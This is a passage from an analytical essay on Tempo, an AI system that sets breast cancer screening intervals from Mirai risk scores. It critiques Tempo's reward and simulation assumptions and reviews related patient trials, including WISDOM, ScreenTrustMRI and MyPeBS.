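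Tempo could account for the harm of false positives with a higher weight on cost if every mammogram carried the same risk of one. But the risk is about twice as high in dense breasts, so the number of mammograms understates the harm if Tempo sends many of its extra mammograms to women with dense breasts. The understatement may be small, because Brentnall and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.15 between Mirai's scores and breast density.

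Overdiagnosis is more serious, because Tempo's reward treats it as a benefit. A woman whose cancer would never have troubled her gains nothing from an earlier diagnosis and has to live with the treatment for longer, but the reward still gives Tempo up to 18 months of credit for finding her cancer sooner. The records do not show which women these are. In *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, Vratanar and Pohar Perme (2026) estimate that 33 percent of the cancers found by screening in Slovenia are overdiagnosed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 25 to 43 percent. Estimates vary with the method, and the meta-analysis that MIT News cites gives 19 percent. Even at the lower figure, a substantial part of the simulated benefit could be no benefit to the women screened.

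### Predicted scores in place of mammograms

A predicted score contains no new information about a woman's breast, so the tests may understate how quickly Tempo would respond to a developing cancer. They may also understate the number of mammograms, because real scores fluctuate more from one image to the next than predicted ones, and a chance rise could bring a woman back early.

The slides report a prediction error below 0.04 on the KL scale at MGH, Karolinska and Emory, both for the risk progression model and for the assumption that scores never change. But the average error can be low just because most scores barely change, so it doesn't show how accurate the predictions are for the few women whose scores jump.

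Gaps in a record can also be informative. Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that filling in missing values may erase signs of clinical attention or create artificial histories. For instance, a woman may have come back after five months because she felt a lump.

Yala's 2022 slides list several gaps besides robustness to risk progression and patient preferences. One is "understanding causal effects from real trajectories", which presumably means learning from women with similar risks who had mammograms at different intervals, instead of assuming what an extra mammogram would have found. Another is designing policies directly from patient data, whereas Tempo's policy uses only each woman's risk assessment. The slides also list the safety of the system in use and "hierarchical action spaces", which perhaps means choosing the type of scan as well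 as its date.

### Counting advanced cancers instead of months

Tempo uses months of earlier detection as a substitute for patient benefit. Brentnall and colleagues call this reward ad hoc and find it unclear how it relates to advanced cancer or to deaths. It ignores whether the cancer was advanced at diagnosis and whether screening or symptoms revealed it. Detecting a small, slow-growing tumour six months earlier brings the same reward as detecting one that is about to spread six months earlier. Zhao, who does not discuss Tempo, argues that a study using a substitute for patient benefit should explain the evidence that connects the two.

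Their own method minimizes the number of advanced cancers, defined as those that have reached the lymph nodes. In England, this is true of about 22 percent of cancers found at screening and 53 percent of interval cancers. If *S* is the share of cancers found at screening, then

share advanced = 0.22 × *S* + 0.53 × (1 − *S*).

*S* depends on the interval. To calculate *S*, Brentnall and colleagues assume that a mammogram finds 92 percent of detectable cancers and that a quarter of undetected cancers begin to cause symptoms each year.

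| Interval | Found at screening | Advanced at diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 87% | 26% |
| 2 years | 76% | 29% |
| 3 years | 67% | 32% |
| 4 years | 60% | 34% |

Multiplying the last column by a woman's risk of cancer gives her risk of advanced cancer. Brentnall and colleagues divided English women into a hundred groups by Mirai score. They then chose a screening interval for each group using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best way to allocate a limited resource. They capped the total number of mammograms at England's current number, which comes from inviting every woman every three years.

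When the choices were screening every one, three or four years, the best solution screened 4 percent of women every year, 64 percent every three years and 32 percent every four years. Women screened every year had a three-year Mirai risk of at least 5.06 percent, and those screened every four years had a risk below 1.56 percent. Over six years, a woman screened every year has four more mammograms than she would now, while a woman screened every four years has on average half a mammogram fewer. Eight women screened every four years therefore offset the extra mammograms of one woman screened every year, which is why the four-year group is eight times as large as the yearly group.

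The model predicts about 18 fewer advanced cancers for every 1,000 diagnosed under the present schedule. Brentnall and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the 1,000 are all cancers or only advanced ones, but they divide by advanced cancers in their calculation. If the 1,000 are all advanced, rescheduling the same number of mammograms would reduce advanced cancers by a modest 1.8 percent.

The estimate is also imprecise, ranging from about 5 to 31 per 1,000 depending on the assumptions, although the best cut-offs stay the same. The low end assumes that screening finds 5 percent fewer of the cancers in women on the one-year and four-year schedules. The model ignores unnecessary biopsies and assumes that every woman attends. It also assumes that cancers progress at the same rate whatever the Mirai score, for which Brentnall and colleagues have no direct evidence. This assumption has much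 the same weakness as Tempo's single detection limit. No woman followed this schedule either, but the estimate measures an outcome closer to survival than Tempo's test does.

Hill and colleagues, including Brentnall, simulated women's lives from age 50, accounting for false positives, missed appointments, treatment costs and deaths. Their version of the one-, three- and four-year schedule used lower cut-offs, 2.20 and 1.23 percent. It required 4.33 mammograms per woman instead of 4.68 and prevented 899 breast cancer deaths among 174,523 women. Another schedule, with intervals of one, two, three or six years, prevented 834 deaths with 3.22 mammograms per woman.

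These gains may be too high, because the total number of cancers in the simulation is virtually the same under every schedule, and extra screening changes when doctors find a cancer but adds no overdiagnosed ones. Hill and colleagues did not test Tempo's policy, and they warn against applying their results to countries that screen more often than Britain. They expect that any of their schedules would save money but make screening less effective where women are already screened every year.

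## What has been tested on patients since

In 2022, Yala and his colleagues said they wanted to study Tempo prospectively with hospitals. A web search in December 2026 found no trial in which Tempo set women's return dates, but it did not systematically cover the trial registries or all of Yala's later papers, so it could have missed a small study. Even a full registry search might miss one. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026), which Yala co-authored, reports a hospital study of Mirai that was exempt from registration.

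Other studies have tested parts of the idea on patients. Some use Mirai or a similar score to decide who gets faster follow-up or an MRI, and others set screening intervals by risk but calculate the risk without Mirai.

### Mirai in a working clinic

Tempo needs a Mirai score soon after each mammogram, and Chung and colleagues showed that a busy clinic can produce one. Between December 2024 and June 2025, they ran Mirai on the mammograms of 4,145 women at a San Francisco safety-net hospital, where 92 percent of patients have public insurance or none. Mirai flagged women whose one-year risk was above a cut-off, which the team had set to capture the highest-risk tenth of 114,229 earlier mammograms from the same health system.

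On one or two days a week, a coordinator offered flagged women an immediate reading, with any further imaging on the same day if possible. Of the 115 women flagged on those days, 100 took part. The 410 women flagged on other days received the usual care and served as the comparison group.

The waits became much shorter. The median time from mammogram to completed diagnostic imaging was 1.3 hours, compared with 35.5 days under usual care, and the median time to biopsy was 20 days instead of 59. Among women whose mammogram led to a cancer diagnosis, the median time to biopsy was 6 days instead of 74, although the fast group included only six such women and the comparison group ten.

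The fast group had 60 cancers per 1,000 women and the flagged comparison group had 24, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). The paper's abstract compares the 60 with 2.3 per 1,000 among women whom Mirai had not flagged. That comparison shows how well Mirai picks out a small group of women with a high rate of cancer, but it doesn't show that faster reading finds more cancers.

Radiologists recalled 31 percent of the fast group for more imaging, compared with 21.5 percent of the comparison group. A quarter of the fast group had a recall that led to no cancer diagnosis, compared with 19 percent of the comparison group. Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists recalled women in the fast group more readily because they knew Mirai had flagged these women and because the women were still in the building. The same could happen with Tempo, since a radiologist who sees a woman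 return after six months can guess that her score was high.

The study changed the speed of follow-up but not the screening intervals. Its cut-off flagged 12.7 percent of women instead of the intended 10, about a quarter more than the hospital had prepared for. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier study of another AI model in which the expected share was 14 percent and the actual share 29 percent. These gaps matter for planning with Tempo, because even if a hospital follows Yala's sensible advice to choose the preference weights by testing them on its past data, the number of mammograms may still be well above the forecast.

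### An MRI for women with high scores

Two American trials use Mirai to choose women for an MRI, which finds tumours that mammograms miss. The first began in February 2024 at UMass Chan Medical School in Massachusetts and aims to enrol 200 women, according to Syfrah (2023), a website that republishes registry entries. One group has high Mirai scores, and the other has a high risk on Tyrer-Cuzick but not on Mirai. Women are not assigned to the groups at random. Both groups are offered an MRI, and the investigators will compare how many cancers it finds in each. In January 2026 the trial (NCT05968157) was still recruiting, and the investigators expected to finish collecting data for its main outcome in June.

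The second trial, *Mirai-MRI* (NCT07121972), is sponsored by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). It began in November 2025 and was still recruiting in May 2026. It will enroll, at four sites, 400 women who have a normal mammogram but a high Mirai score. Each woman will get an MRI, within 12 months of the mammogram according to Syfrah. Because every woman gets the scan, the trial can measure how many cancers MRI finds but not whether it improves their outcomes.

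A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, included a randomized comparison. Its senior author is Fredrik Strand of the Tempo team, and *The Lancet* published the results online on 30 November 2026. The trial used a different AI score, AISmartDensity, which estimates the chance that a mammogram has missed a cancer. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that the score flagged 4,555 of 59,810 women with normal mammograms, or 7.6 percent. Of the flagged women, 1,315 joined the randomized part. Half were offered an MRI in addition to ordinary screening, and the other half were offered ordinary screening alone.

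Over the next 27 months, the investigators counted cancers found late, which they defined as interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) gives the rates as 4.8 per 1,000 women with the MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it. If the two groups were about the same size, those rates amount to roughly 3 women and 17 women. With so few cases, the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear. Most of the difference came from interval cancers, which were lower by 19.4 per 1,000 in the MRI group.

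This trial is the best evidence so far that acting on an AI score from a normal mammogram can find cancers sooner. It gives less support to Tempo's plan of bringing high-risk women back for another mammogram, because a tumour hidden on the first one may still be hidden six months later. The trial also did not test longer gaps between screenings for women with low scores. Gudmundsson reports just under 3 late-found cancers per 1,000 in that group, but those women kept to the ordinary Swedish schedule.

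MRI may also add to overdiagnosis. CancerNetwork's *AI-Based Score May Detect Missed Cancers After Negative Mammography* covers the trial's earlier results, in which MRI found about 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 26 per 1,000 that were found late without MRI. Some of the extra cancers would have turned up as small tumours at the next mammogram, and some might never have caused trouble. Strand's team says longer follow-up is needed to learn whether the MRIs affect deaths. The AI score is still a research tool and is not approved for clinical use.

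### Screening intervals set by risk

The WISDOM trial comes closest to testing Tempo's central idea, because it varied women's screening intervals according to their risk. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening*, by Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, reported the results in *JAMA* in December 2025. The trial randomly assigned 28,372 American women aged 40 to 74 to annual mammograms or to a schedule based on risk, and followed them for a median of 5.1 years. The team did not use Mirai, but calculated risk from nine genes, a score that combines many small genetic variants, and the BCSC clinical model. Fixed cut-offs then put each woman in the risk-based group on one of four schedules.

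| Risk group | Share of women | Schedule | Biopsies per 100,000 woman-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest: five-year risk of 6% or more, or a high-risk gene variant | 2% | MRI and mammogram in turn, six months apart | 6,647 |
| Elevated: top 2.5% of risk for her age | 8% | Mammogram every year | 3,207 |
| Average | 63% | Mammogram every two years | 1,173 |
| Low: aged 40 to 49 with a five-year risk below 1.3% | 27% | None until age 50 or a risk of 1.3% | 981 |

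The main safety outcome was cancer at stage IIB or higher, which roughly means a tumour over 5 cm, or one over 2 cm that has reached the lymph nodes. There were 21 such cancers in the risk-based group and 31 in the annual group, or 30.0 and 48.0 per 100,000 woman-years. The difference was −18.0 (95 percent confidence interval −40.2 to 4.1). Because the interval includes zero, the trial did not show that risk-based screening prevents advanced cancers. However, Fernandez (2025) writes in UCSF's announcement, *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, that it can lower the chance of them.

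The trial did show noninferiority, meaning that the new schedule was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was a lenient 50 additional cancers per 100,000 woman-years, which would have allowed a rate double the annual group's. The result was well within that margin, as the upper end of the confidence interval was an increase of 4.1, less than a tenth of the annual group's rate.

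This reassurance depends on how different the two groups' screening was. The risk-based group had about 4 fewer mammograms per 100 women per year. If every woman had followed her initial schedule, the difference would have been nearly 60. The American College of Radiology, quoted in a reposted news article, *risk based breast cancer screening* (2026), criticized the trial for "substantial nonadherence" and pointed out that women in the two lower-risk groups had more mammograms than recommended. Missed appointments in the annual group would also have narrowed the gap. So WISDOM shows that offering these schedules was safe, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when low-risk women actually wait longer.

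None of the women at highest risk had a cancer at stage IIB or above. But there were only about 280 of them, and at the annual group's average rate, a group that size would have had fewer than one such cancer in five years. Because their risk was higher than average, the result is encouraging, but it is not strong evidence for screening them twice a year.

Esserman and colleagues had also hoped that risk-based screening would reduce biopsies, but it did not. The biopsy rate was 98.7 per 100,000 woman-years higher in the risk-based group (confidence interval −17.9 to 215.3). The rates in the table suggest that the two highest risk groups, a tenth of the women, had more than a quarter of the biopsies. The finding that fewer mammograms did not lead to fewer biopsies matters for Tempo because it measures the burden of screening only by the number of mammograms.

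Of the 18,031 women who joined WISDOM but declined randomization, 89 percent chose risk-based screening, though women who sign up for such a study are probably more likely than most to favor it. Participants also answered a questionnaire every year, and the team could change a woman's schedule if her risk factors changed. Tempo lacks this advantage, because a woman with a three-year interval gets no new Mirai score until her next screening.

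A larger European trial, MyPeBS, is still running. It recruited 53,143 women aged 40 to 70 in Belgium, France, Israel, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom between 2019 and 2023. According to CORDIS's *International Randomized Study Comparing personalized, Risk-Stratified to Standard Breast Cancer Screening*, half follow their region's standard programme and half get more or less screening depending on their risk. Syfrah adds that the risk estimate uses clinical scores and genetic variants, and that the schedules differ for four years, after which every woman has a final mammogram. The main outcome is cancer at stage 2 or higher.

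The last women to join MyPeBS should finish their four years around the middle of 2027. *Unanswered questions*, an April 2026 paper on health professionals' views of the trial, describes it as ongoing, and searches of the web and the medical database PubMed found no main results. European programmes generally invite women every two or three years, so MyPeBS may provide more evidence than WISDOM about gaps longer than two years between screenings.

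### Better prediction and better outcomes

Kenny Lin, an American family doctor, says nobody knows whether more accurate prediction of breast cancer risk improves the outcomes that matter to patients. He was writing in a newsletter about Clairity Breast, a five-year risk test from Lehman's company that one digital health firm sells for $249. The health journalist Gary Schwitzer excerpted the newsletter in October 2026 in *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026). In trials that chose women by their estimated risk, drugs such as tamoxifen reduced diagnoses of breast cancer but not deaths from it. Lin argues that without better evidence, AI tests may only add to costs.

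Schwitzer also reports two doctors' warnings to *The New York Times*. Gilbert Welch, of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, expects more biopsies and more overdiagnosis among women with high scores. Debra Monticciolo, of the American College of Radiology, is concerned that women with low scores will think they can stop worrying about cancer.

The ScreenTrustMRI results came out after Lin wrote and weaken Lin's argument somewhat. Women with high scores had fewer late-found cancers when they were offered an MRI, so the score was useful in that trial. But Lin's objection still stands on deaths, because fewer late-found cancers does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes another study in which MRI found more early cancers than mammography in high-risk women without lowering the rate of advanced ones. WISDOM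 did not show a reduction in advanced cancers either.

It applies less directly to Tempo than to a risk test sold on its own. Clairity Breast gives a woman a risk score to discuss with her doctor, whereas Tempo recommends a date for her next screening. Tempo could also be worthwhile without saving any lives, if it spared low-risk women some mammograms and their cancers were found no later. Screening low-risk women less often is the part of the idea with the least evidence, and Monticciolo's warning applies to it.

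### What a trial of Tempo would need

The most direct test would randomly assign women to screening dates chosen by Tempo or to the local programme's existing schedule, which in Sweden would not be annual. A third group, screened at intervals set by a few simple cut-offs in Mirai risk scores, would show whether reinforcement learning adds any benefit.

The investigators would have to fix the preference weights before the first woman enrolled. Otherwise, a clinic short of appointments might raise the weight on cost halfway through, and the trial would then have tested a mixture of two schedules. Chung's experience suggests leaving some spare capacity from the start.

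Advanced cancers would be a better main outcome than months of earlier detection, but they are rare. WISDOM's revised plan called for about 72,000 woman-years in each group to test its lenient margin. Halving the margin would take about four times as many, or nearly 290,000. Interval cancers are more common and would give an answer sooner, but their number depends partly on the schedule, because a woman with three years between mammograms has more time to develop one than a woman with six months. A trial would therefore need to count both advanced and interval cancers over the same period for every woman, with a final mammogram as in MyPeBS, so that a schedule doesn't look safe because some cancers haven't been found yet.

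Such a study would also have to count recalls and biopsies, preferably with radiologists who don't know which schedule each woman is on. It would need to record both the date Tempo recommended and the date each woman actually came, including any mammograms she had elsewhere. Otherwise the investigators might conclude that a three-year gap is safe when the women they studied had been screened sooner.
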